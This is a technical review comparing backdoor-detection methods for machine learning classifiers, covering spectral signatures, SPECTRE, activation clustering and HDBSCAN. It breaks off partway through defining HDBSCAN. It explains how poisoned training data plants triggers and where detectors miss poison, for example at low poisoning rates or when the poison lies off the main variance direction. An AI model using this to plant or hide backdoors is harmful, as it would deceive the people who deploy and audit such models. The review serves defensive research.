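# Backdoor detection in machine learning models: spectral signatures, HDBSCAN, isolation forests, Neural Cleanse and STRIP compared

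## What a backdoor is and where a detector can look

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine learning model give an output an attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan". Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A backdoor makes a classifier assign the attacker's target label to inputs that contain the trigger.

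Few people who use a large model control everything that went into it. They take training data from public collections, pay other companies to train the model, or download a finished model and adapt it, and each of these gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor. Among detection methods, spectral signatures, HDBSCAN clustering and isolation forests search the training data for the examples used to plant the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches the trained model for a trigger, and STRIP tests inputs as they arrive.

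### How a backdoor enters a classifier

Most later work starts from the example in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and added them to the training set. A standard network trained on this mixture learned to read digits and also to give the attacker's label when the corner was bright. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the added images, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the images with the trigger.

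They then repeated the attack on a network that classifies American traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. With each trigger, the network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network made the same mistake.

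Accuracy on clean test data does not reveal a backdoor, because none of the test inputs carries the trigger. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who accepts a model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. A backdoored model can meet that threshold as easily as an honestly trained one, because the threshold does not constrain what the model does when the trigger is present. In the traffic-sign experiment, the honestly trained network averaged 90.0% on clean images, and the three backdoored networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs did fall, from 88.3% to 76.3%, in the network backdoored with the bomb trigger. But a customer could recognize that drop only by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, which a customer who has outsourced the training usually lacks.

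Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had never handled a poisoned image might. The retrained network was slightly more accurate on clean images than its counterpart without a backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%), but when the trigger was present its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the counterpart.

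### Kinds of poisoning and trigger

A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered to teach the model the backdoor. The poisoning rate, written ε, is the share of such samples, but papers calculate it from different totals. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, divide by the size of the whole training set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, divide by the size of one class. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, they found that 250 poisoned images could be enough to make the model assign the target label to more than 90% of triggered test images. Those 250 images are 5% of one class and 0.5% of the training set. Detection is easier at the higher share, so it helps a detector to examine each class separately.

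Dirty-label poisoning, as in BadNets, gives the altered samples a false label. A careful person or a trustworthy second classifier could notice that the label doesn't match the image. The target class also ends up containing two populations, its own images and images that belong to other classes. Clean-label poisoning keeps the labels correct, so a label audit finds nothing, and the poisoned samples belong in the target class. However, clean-label attacks can require a high poisoning rate before the classifier learns the trigger well, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Detectors have also been tested less on these attacks than the size of the literature suggests. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of papers test their defences only on dirty-label attacks.

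Triggers also differ between attacks. The BadNets patch looks the same on every image, and in its most common form it works on images of any class. Neural Cleanse and STRIP both rely on this. Neural Cleanse uses optimisation to search for a small input change that makes the model give every input the same label, a method called trigger inversion. STRIP blends other images into the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

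A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, so the change that Neural Cleanse looks for may not exist, and blending in an image from another class may stop the trigger from working. In practice, the trigger can also work on some inputs from other classes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger caused 98.20% of images from seven source classes to be labeled "horse". It had the same effect on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, which were not source classes. They excluded such triggers from their threat model, which is their set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can each do.

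A sample-specific trigger differs from input to input, so trigger inversion has no single pattern to recover. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, conclude that many classical tools work against reusable patches but have difficulty with sample-specific triggers. They also describe attackers who bypass the training data and alter the weights of a finished model. Such an attack may leave no trace in the training data for a detector to find.

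### The training set, the finished model and the incoming input

A defender can search the training set, examine the trained model, or monitor the inputs the model receives in use. Which of these is possible usually depends on the circumstances.

Searching the training set makes sense for someone who collects data from outside and trains the model in-house. Tran and colleagues assume this situation. Their attacker can tamper with the data and knows the network's design and the training algorithm, but does not do the training. When training is outsourced, the customer may well own a copy of the training data, but a dishonest trainer adds the poisoned samples to a different copy, so the customer's copy is clean. Gao and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that an attacker would hand over the poisoned data, so they regard methods that search it as ineffective in their setting.

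The remaining place to look is the model. Li and colleagues give two ordinary reasons why a defender may have nothing else: a company or government may have bought the model without any right to see the data, or the system may be so old that the data is lost. Research has concentrated on the model. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training and 33% during it, while those that act before training and the hybrids together make up less than 5%.

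Defences that act on a trained model commonly assume the defender has a small set of clean samples. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), for instance, assumes the defender has the trained network, some correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to test the network. In the more recent *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has the model but no samples, clean or poisoned, and must determine whether the model contains a backdoor and, if so, which class it affects.

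Screening inputs requires the least knowledge of the model, but it happens after the model is deployed. STRIP can raise an alarm only when a triggered input arrives, so a lack of alarms before then is no evidence that the model is clean. It also needs the probability that the model assigns to each class, which not every service returns. *STEP* (2026), a study of backdoors in audio models, assumes an interface that returns only the predicted label and describes this as standard for deployed prediction services. A defender with only that interface could not compute STRIP's score as Gao and colleagues define it.

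The table lists what each of the five detectors requires. HDBSCAN and isolation forests are general-purpose algorithms that predate the backdoor problem. HDBSCAN groups densely packed points and labels the rest as noise, while an isolation forest picks out points that are rare and different. Both can run on raw data features or on representations, which are the vectors of activations that a network computes for its inputs at a chosen layer.

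| Detector | Training data | Model weights | Output probabilities | Clean samples | Guess of the poisoning rate | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Yes, of a network trained on that data | No | No | Yes, an upper bound | Suspect training samples |
| HDBSCAN | Yes | Only when run on representations | No | No | No, but a minimum cluster size | Groups of training samples, some of them suspect |
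| Isolation forest | Yes | Only when run on representations | No | No | Optional, to set the cut-off | Suspect training samples, each with an anomaly score |
| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes, to compute gradients | Yes | Yes | No | A verdict on the model, the target label and a reconstructed trigger |
| STRIP | No | No | Yes | Yes, labels unnecessary | No | A verdict on one input |

Some of these entries depend on how one uses the method. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), for example, ran the isolation forest with its default parameters, and so without an estimate of how much of the data was poisoned. Gao and colleagues list Neural Cleanse as a black-box method because they reserve "white-box" for methods that read a network's inner neurons. But Neural Cleanse finds triggers by gradient descent through the network, and an ordinary prediction service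 does not supply gradients.

Spectral signatures, HDBSCAN and isolation forests can be called data-centric because they return suspect training samples. Neural Cleanse and STRIP can be called model-centric because they judge a trained model, or judge inputs by how the model responds. This division is useful but imprecise, because the spectral signatures method also depends on a model. It trains a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned samples, and then looks for outliers among the representations that the network computes. Tran and colleagues needed the network because the signal was too weak to detect when they applied the same test directly to the images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of computer code, starts with the same training step.

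One consequence is that the defender must train the model twice, once to find the poisoned samples and again after removing them. Another is that searching the data seems to work best when the model has learned the backdoor thoroughly. In the main results of Tran and colleagues, one round of removal eliminated every poisoned image for all attacks that had succeeded on more than 95% of triggered images. The weakest attack had succeeded on 74.2%, and 57 of its 250 poisoned images remained.

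### Measuring detection, and measuring whether the backdoor is gone

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. An item is a training sample for the three methods that search the data, an incoming input for STRIP, and a whole model for Neural Cleanse. For STRIP, Gao and colleagues call the false positive rate the false rejection rate. They also report a false acceptance rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that STRIP fails to flag, or one minus the true positive rate. Measuring Neural Cleanse's rates precisely would require many models. Wang and colleagues tested six infected models and their clean originals, so a single miss would have lowered the true positive rate by 17 percentage points.

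Because poisoned items are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the flagged items are clean. Tran and colleagues discard 1.5 times as many samples from each class as the presumed number of poisoned ones. With 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, that is 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Even if these include all 250 poisoned images, the other 3,500 are clean. The true positive rate is then 100% and the false positive rate 7%, but more than nine in ten of the discarded images are clean. This may be an acceptable loss for someone cleaning a large training set, but a run-time filter that rejected 7% of legitimate inputs would be much harder to accept.

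Neither rate measures the backdoor itself, so researchers also use the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. It does not always fall to zero when the backdoor is gone, because even a network without a backdoor makes mistakes. In one test by Tran and colleagues, where the target label was "cat", a network trained on clean data put 8.00% of the triggered images into that class, so the 8.30% measured after removal and retraining counted as a success.

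A high true positive rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate after retraining, which depends on how many poisoned samples are left and how potent they are. Even a few can be enough. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, every attack reached a success rate of 100%, even with only 1% of the training set poisoned. If an attacker poisons 5% of such a training set and a detector finds and removes four-fifths of the poisoned samples, about 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned. If those samples teach the trigger as well as the average poisoned sample does, the attack will succeed as often as it did before the removal.

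In the CIFAR-10 case with 57 leftover images, the true positive rate was nearly the same, at 77%, but the outcome was the opposite. After retraining, the attack succeeded on 2.00% of triggered images, against 1.20% for a network trained only on clean data. The detection rate alone would not have distinguished the two cases. Researchers can distinguish them by retraining and measuring attack success because they planted the trigger, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot run that test.

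## Finding poisoned samples with spectral signatures (2018)

Dirty-label poisoning mixes clean and poisoned samples in the target class, so Tran and colleagues looked for a numerical trace of the poisoned samples in the network's representations. They called it a spectral signature, after the spectrum of a covariance matrix, which describes how widely a set of points spreads in each of its main directions. Their filter finds the direction in which the samples of a class spread most and discards the samples farthest out along it.

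### The algorithm

Given an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. Take the n samples that carry one label and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each at a chosen layer.
3. Compute the mean R̂ of these n vectors and subtract it from each of them. The centred vectors form the rows of a matrix M.
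4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred points have the greatest variance.
5. Give each sample the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
6. Discard the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the presumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from random starting weights on the remaining data.

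The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target label. Tran and colleagues use ε for three quantities. In the pseudocode it is a number of samples, in the theory it is the poisoned share of a class, and in the results it is the number of poisoned images divided by the 5,000 clean images in the class. Adding 500 poisoned images is therefore "10%" in the results but 500/5,500, or 9.1%, in the theory.

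### Why the filter fails on raw pixels

Photographs of birds differ in background, colour and pose, so their pixel values spread widely in many directions. A one-pixel trigger changes only three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The poisoned images also show something other than birds, but even this difference is lost in the general variation. The signal was therefore too weak when Tran and colleagues ran the filter on the images themselves. Switching off the random flips and shifts normally used in training, which move the trigger around, did not help.

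The trigger alone is enough to predict a poisoned sample's label, so training amplifies its signal in the network's representations. By the later layers, the representations of poisoned samples have shifted as a group away from those of clean samples. Tran and colleagues found that projection on the top singular vector separated the two groups clearly, while the length of each representation vector and its projection on a random direction did not separate them well.

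The filter worked on many of the later layers. The published results come from the second-to-last block of the network, where the filter removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender can't choose a layer that way without already knowing which images are poisoned.

### How far apart the two groups must be

The theory treats one class as a mixture F of two distributions, clean samples D with weight 1 − ε and poisoned samples W with weight ε. Let μ_F be the mean of the mixture and v the direction of its greatest variance. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t such that

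- Pr[|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t] < ε for a clean sample X, and
- Pr[|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t] < ε for a poisoned sample X.

Less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond the threshold along v, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples fall short of it. Discarding the outermost samples then removes nearly all the poisoned ones. But clean samples can so outnumber poisoned ones that a fraction ε of them is almost as many as all the poisoned samples. Removing only as many samples as were poisoned could therefore miss some, and the factor of 1.5 provides a margin.

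The main lemma gives a sufficient condition for this separation. Let Δ be the difference between the clean and poisoned means, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If ε is below one half and ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, then the two groups are ε-spectrally separable.

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms together contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term, which comes from the gap between the means, adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. Under the lemma's condition this is at least 6(1 − ε)σ², which is more than 3σ². The proof uses this to show that the direction of greatest variance lies within about 35 degrees of Δ. The remaining step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that at most σ²/t² of each group lies farther than t from the group's mean along a given direction.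 To reduce that bound to ε, t has to be σ/√ε, so the gap between the groups must grow as ε shrinks.

The required distance is √(6/ε) times σ. That is about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 11.0σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%. Rare poison is harder to find because it adds little variance and so has little effect on the direction v. Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, and their version for finite training sets uses 10.

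### Comparing the lemma with measured values

The paper reports enough statistics to check this condition for two attacks. One put planes with a trigger into the "bird" class, and the other put cars into the "cat" class. Adding the poison moves the class mean by ε‖Δ‖. If 500 poisoned images joined 5,000 clean ones, ε is 1/11, so multiplying the reported shift by 11 gives ‖Δ‖, the distance between the clean and poisoned means. Squaring the top singular value of the clean images and dividing by 5,000 gives their largest variance in any direction.

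| | Planes labelled as birds | Cars labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Reported shift in the class mean | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Implied distance between the means | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| Reported top singular value, clean images | 1,194.2 | 1,016.9 |
| Implied σ | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Distance in units of σ | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Distance the lemma requires | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Both attacks fall well short of the lemma's condition, but the filter still worked. The results appear to cover the same two attacks, and there the filter missed 7 of the 500 planes and none of the 500 cars.

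The count of 500 poisoned images is an assumption, because the paper does not give the number alongside these statistics. A related figure plots 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, and the paper mentions that 5% was too little to plant the backdoor properly in these two examples. With 250 poisoned images, the distances would be 7.7σ and 10.7σ, still short of the 11.2σ then required. The paper is inconsistent about whether the singular values belong to the centred matrix or to its covariance. If they belong to the covariance, σ is larger and the distances fall to 2.0σ and 2.5σ. Any extra variance among the poisoned images would reduce the distances further.

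So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality covers even the worst possible distribution, and real representations are presumably easier to separate. The lemma explains why the filter can work, but we can't use it to predict when the filter will fail. A defender couldn't check the condition anyway without knowing which samples were poisoned.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues list 18 attacks on a residual network, each run once with 250 and once with 500 poisoned images added to the target class. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes, mostly with random positions and colours. In 20 of the 36 runs, one pass of the filter removed every poisoned image from the training set. In 12 runs it left between one and seven. In the other four, all with 250 poisoned images, it left 10, 14, 24 and 57.

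Retraining then brought the attack success rate to no more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and about 93%, so the loss of clean training data did little visible harm. The results were similar on VGG, an older network design. Tran and colleagues used 500 poisoned images there because 250 often failed to plant the backdoor. The filter removed all the poisoned images in 13 of 18 runs and left 23 in the worst run.

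### What the defender pays

The filter discards a fixed number of samples, so its success depends on how well the defender guesses the number of poisoned ones. Suppose a defender expects at most 250 poisoned images in a class that actually contains 500. The filter discards 375 images, so at least 125 poisoned images survive even if every discarded image was poisoned. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE*, a later attempt to repair the filter, that 125 could be enough for an attack to succeed on 63% of triggered images. Guessing too high is safer but discards more clean data from every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose.

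The filter also doesn't establish that anyone has poisoned the data. It discards the samples with the highest scores whether the class is poisoned or clean. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents a detector that also examines representations, therefore lists spectral signatures as a way to repair a model but not to detect a backdoor.

Comparing scores across classes doesn't solve this problem. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies the filter to medical imaging models, notes that raw scores are not comparable between classes. It instead ranks samples by score within each class and flags the top 10%, so it also flags a tenth of every clean class. To reduce these false alarms, it requires a second, clustering-based detector to flag the same sample, which means the combination can't find any poisoned sample that the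 filter alone would miss.

### Clean samples that look like poison

A clean class can also contain a minority that differs from the rest. One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues objected that the method assumes a clean class has no subpopulations, and gave the example of a "mammals" class containing bears, dogs and cats. After reading the reply, the reviewer was still concerned that Tran and colleagues had not tested benign outliers or classes with several distinct clusters. Two of the four reviewers also asked what would happen if an attacker tried to evade the filter.

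The published paper includes a test of a mixed class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and ran attacks in both directions between pets and cars. When the poisoned images were cars labelled as pets, the filter removed all of them in each of eight runs. When they were pets labelled as cars, it left at most six. After retraining, no attack succeeded on more than 0.3% of triggered images.

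This is reassuring about broad classes but doesn't really answer the point about outliers. Cats and dogs are equally common in CIFAR-10, so the mean of the merged class lies midway between them and neither group stands out. Suppose instead that 5% of a class consists of clean but unusual images, such as birds photographed at night. The covariance formula applies to them just as it does to poison, and if their mean is far enough from the rest, the filter will discard them. Overall accuracy might barely change, even though the model would lose most of its training examples of difficult cases.

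### When the poison lies in another direction

The filter missed many strong attacks in later tests, although Tran and colleagues' results had suggested that a strong attack leaves a strong signature.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the filter on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and three pairs from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Each ImageNet target class held 800 genuine and 400 poisoned images. The filter removed between 0 and 174 of the 400, and the attacks still succeeded on 55% to 97% of triggered images after retraining. On the three GTSRB pairs, it removed 23, 105 and 215 of 800 poisoned images.

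The headline figures make the filter look somewhat worse than it was. The researchers removed 15% of the samples, which is 1.5 times a poisoning rate of 10%, but a third of each ImageNet target class was poisoned. The filter could discard only 180 of 1,200 images, so it could catch at most 45% of the poisoned ones. In the best result, 174 of the 180 discarded images were poisoned. A similar limit probably applied to the traffic signs, where the average class had about 820 genuine images. But the filter also did badly within this limit. In five of the ten ImageNet pairs, it caught fewer than 90 poisoned images, while discarding 180 images at random would have caught about 60.

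PiDAn, which needs a few clean samples, identified at least 95% of the poisoned samples on both datasets, with false positive rates between 3% and 13%. The representations therefore contained the information needed to detect the samples that spectral signatures missed, but the top singular vector often didn't point in the direction that separated poisoned samples from clean ones.

Hayase and colleagues reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10, where they reproduced the original set-up with trucks labelled as deer. They gave both the original filter and SPECTRE the correct number of poisoned images, so a wrong estimate of that number cannot explain these results.

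| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Caught by original filter | Attack success afterwards | Caught by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Pattern across the whole image | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
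| Pattern across the whole image | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 96.8% | 249 | 0.1% |
| Pattern across the whole image | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 91.6% | 123 | 0.0% |

With 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the original filter seems to have made the attack more effective. It removed only clean images, and the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the lost clean data. However, the removals raised the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, and each success rate comes from a single training run, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

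The result for the pattern trigger is more damaging to the idea behind the filter. The network had learned this backdoor about as well as a network can, yet the filter caught only 19 of 500 poisoned images. Detection also varied with the choice of classes. Across nine other class pairs, each with 500 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the filter caught between 195 and 491.

The lemma helps to explain these failures, because its σ² is the largest variance in any direction. For example, a class's clean samples might have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. An attacker adds poisoned samples that make up 5% of the class and have the same variances, but whose mean is 12 units away in the second direction. Along that direction the poison is 12 standard deviations from the clean mean and easy to recognise. But it raises the variance there only from 1 to about 8, so the top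 singular vector still follows the first direction, where poisoned and clean samples look alike. The lemma's σ is 10, so the groups are only 1.2σ apart.

One response is to examine more directions. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, working on models of code, extended the filter from the top singular vector to the top k, according to *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025). This helps if the poison appears in one of the next few directions, but it doesn't reduce the clean variation that hides it.

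### Whitening the data first

SPECTRE reduces that variation by whitening the data, rescaling the representations so that the clean samples have the same variance in every direction. In the invented class, whitening leaves a variance of 1 in the first direction and about 8 in the second, so the top singular vector now points toward the poisoned samples. The groups are 12σ apart, which satisfies the lemma's requirement of 11.0σ.

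Whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. An ordinary estimate from the mixture includes the variance that the poison added, so using it would shrink the direction that whitening is supposed to expose. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which compares the spread of the data with that of a Gaussian distribution, discards the points responsible for any excess, and repeats until no excess remains.

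The estimator's guarantee assumes Gaussian clean data and on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions, so d² alone is almost 17 million, while a class has 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE first projects the data onto its top k singular vectors to make the estimate feasible. If k is too small, the projection can lose the direction that separates the poison, and if k is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. With k fixed at 20, the method removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none of it in the worst case. Choosing k automatically raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

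The scoring changes too. If h̃ᵢ is the whitened representation of a sample and Σ̃ the covariance of all the whitened data, the sample's score is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1))

When α is 0, Q is the identity matrix and the score is the vector's squared length divided by k, so all directions count equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction, as in the original filter. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which gives most weight to the directions with unusual variance without relying on just one. In one test with 500 poisoned images, even after whitening, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while α = 4 left none.

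Both the whitening and the robust covariance estimate improved detection. Of 250 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE caught 131 without whitening, 203 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and 249 when it used the robust estimate. On clean-label attacks, it removed every poisoned image whenever the attack had succeeded more than 10% of the time. The original filter had missed most or all of the poisoned images when there were 125 or fewer.

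Unlike the original method, SPECTRE discards samples from only one class. It runs the search for k on every class and treats the one with the highest average score as the target. It selected the right class for every attack that had succeeded on more than 33% of triggered images. But the procedure always selects a class, so on its own it still can't show that a dataset is clean. SPECTRE also needs an estimate of ε, both to compute the robust covariance and to set the number of samples to discard, which is again 1.5 times the presumed number of poisoned samples.

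The approach has some theoretical support. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* studies training in which many participants contribute updates without pooling their data. It proves, in a simplified setting, that a training scheme using SPECTRE as its filter prevents the model from learning the backdoor. The scheme also stops training early, so the proof does not show that the filter is enough by itself.

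Hayase and colleagues found limits to the repair when they varied the classes and used poison that does not share a single direction. With planes labelled as trucks, SPECTRE caught 374 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time after retraining. With dogs labelled as cats, it caught 1 of 125, and the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% without any defence. The researchers suspect that in such cases the clean and poisoned representations had merged before the layer they examined, in which case no rescaling at that layer could have separated them.

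## Finding poisoned samples by clustering, from k-means to HDBSCAN

A spectral filter scores each sample in a class by how far out it lies in one direction or, with SPECTRE, in a few. A clustering method instead divides the class into groups of similar samples and looks for a group of poisoned ones. The poisoned samples must lie close together and apart from the clean ones, but they do not have to stand out along the direction of greatest variance. The clustering algorithm returns only groups, so the defender needs a separate rule to determine whether any of them is poisoned.

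### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, the same year as spectral signatures. They reasoned that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. It recognizes a genuine speed-limit sign by its features, but it classifies a poisoned stop sign as a speed limit because it detects stop-sign features together with the trigger. The network's internal activations should therefore differ even though the output is the same.

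Like spectral signatures, the method first trains the network on the untrusted data and records a representation of every training sample, here from the last hidden layer. It then takes three more steps.

1. Reduce the vectors of each class to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other. Distances mean less in spaces with very many dimensions.
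2. Split each class in two with k-means, which assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
3. Apply a rule to decide whether either group is poisoned.

On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the split separated clean from poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 99.96%. The same procedure on raw pixels reached only 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8%, so this method also depends on the network having learned the trigger. Chen and colleagues separated the two groups perfectly on traffic signs and on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up word at the end of the text.

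They proposed three rules for the last step. The size rule flags a cluster if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share an attacker could have poisoned. The silhouette rule flags the smaller cluster if the two clusters have a high silhouette score, a standard measure of separation that is near 0 when clusters overlap and near 1 when they are far apart.

The relabelling rule tests a suspect cluster by training a new network without it and then using that network to classify the cluster's samples. If the network gives l samples their training-set label and p samples the most common other label, the score is l/p. A score below 1 suggests that the samples are mislabelled.

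Chen and colleagues tried these rules on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

| Measure | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Relabelling score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

The size rule barely separated the two versions. In a class of warning signs with 30% poisoned samples, the smaller cluster held 29% of the samples, while two clean classes split 30 to 70. The silhouette scores overlapped, and the warning signs scored 0.09 whether or not they contained poison. Only the relabelling score left a wide gap. Chen and colleagues recommend it as the best of the three, although it requires training another network.

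The relabelling rule also identifies the class that the poisoned samples came from, which allows a quick repair. After restoring the correct labels on MNIST, Chen and colleagues needed 14 more training passes to remove the backdoor, compared with 80 to train a new network. But the rule depends on dirty-label poisoning. Clean-label poisoned samples already carry the correct label, so a network trained without them would presumably give them that same label, and their cluster would pass as clean.

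### The weakness of forcing two clusters

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data contain poison. On a clean class the split is arbitrary, so the defender relies entirely on the rule applied afterwards to decide whether a cluster is poisoned.

k-means can also make the wrong split when the poisoned group is small. It looks for the division that most reduces the squared distances between samples and their cluster's centre, and halving a large clean group can reduce them more than separating a small poisoned one. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ in the direction in which the class spreads most, and that their means lie a distance Δ apart in another direction. If ε is the poisoned share of the class, separating the poison lowers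 the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Halving the class along its widest direction lowers it by 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². Separating the poison is then the better split only if Δ exceeds about 2.7σ at a poisoning rate of 10%, 5.2σ at 2.4% and 8.0σ at 1%.

Chen and colleagues report poisoning rates of roughly 10% to 33% of a class, at which this problem is mild. But Hayase and colleagues planted working backdoors in CIFAR-10 with 125 images, about 2.4% of the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) conclude in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* that this problem makes activation clustering perform poorly at very small poisoning rates. Activation clustering was an early, popular method, and later multi-method tests often include it.

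Varied classes are a less clear-cut problem. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of other digits, and k-means still separated clean from poisoned samples with an accuracy of about 99.9%. They suggest that the network had no reason to learn the differences between 7, 8 and 9, but had to distinguish them from the digits in the poisoned images. Guo and colleagues, however, found that clean classes split into several clusters in practice. If a class contains daytime photographs, night-time photographs and a little poison, a two-way split may separate day from night and leave the poison mixed with one of them. The relabelling rule could then miss the poison, because most samples in the mixed cluster have correct labels.

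Some triggers may not produce a separate cluster. The 2021 overview gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, but SPECTRE found nearly all such samples in several tests by Hayase and colleagues, so the outcome seems to depend on the network and on the method used to examine its representations. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores for sets of clean images overlapped heavily with those for sets that also contained triggered images, and many clean sets had the higher scores. However, that test used triggers discovered in unpoisoned networks, which had never trained on samples carrying them. It therefore shows a limit of activation clustering, but not how the method performs on poisoned training data.

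### How HDBSCAN forms clusters

HDBSCAN does not require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave samples unclustered. Campello, Moulavi and Sander published it in 2013 as an extension of DBSCAN, which defines a cluster as a region where points are dense. For a fixed radius r and a number k, DBSCAN calls a point a core point if at least k points lie within r of it, and it puts core points within r of one another in the same cluster. A single radius works badly when some groups are tight and others loose, so HDBSCAN in effect runs through every radius and keeps the clusters that persist longest.

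McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, set out the definitions as follows.

The core distance κ(x) is the distance from point x to its kth nearest neighbour. It is smaller in denser regions.

**Mutual reachability distance.** For two different points x and y, this is the largest of three numbers:

d_mr(x, y) = max{κ(x), κ(y), d(x, y)}

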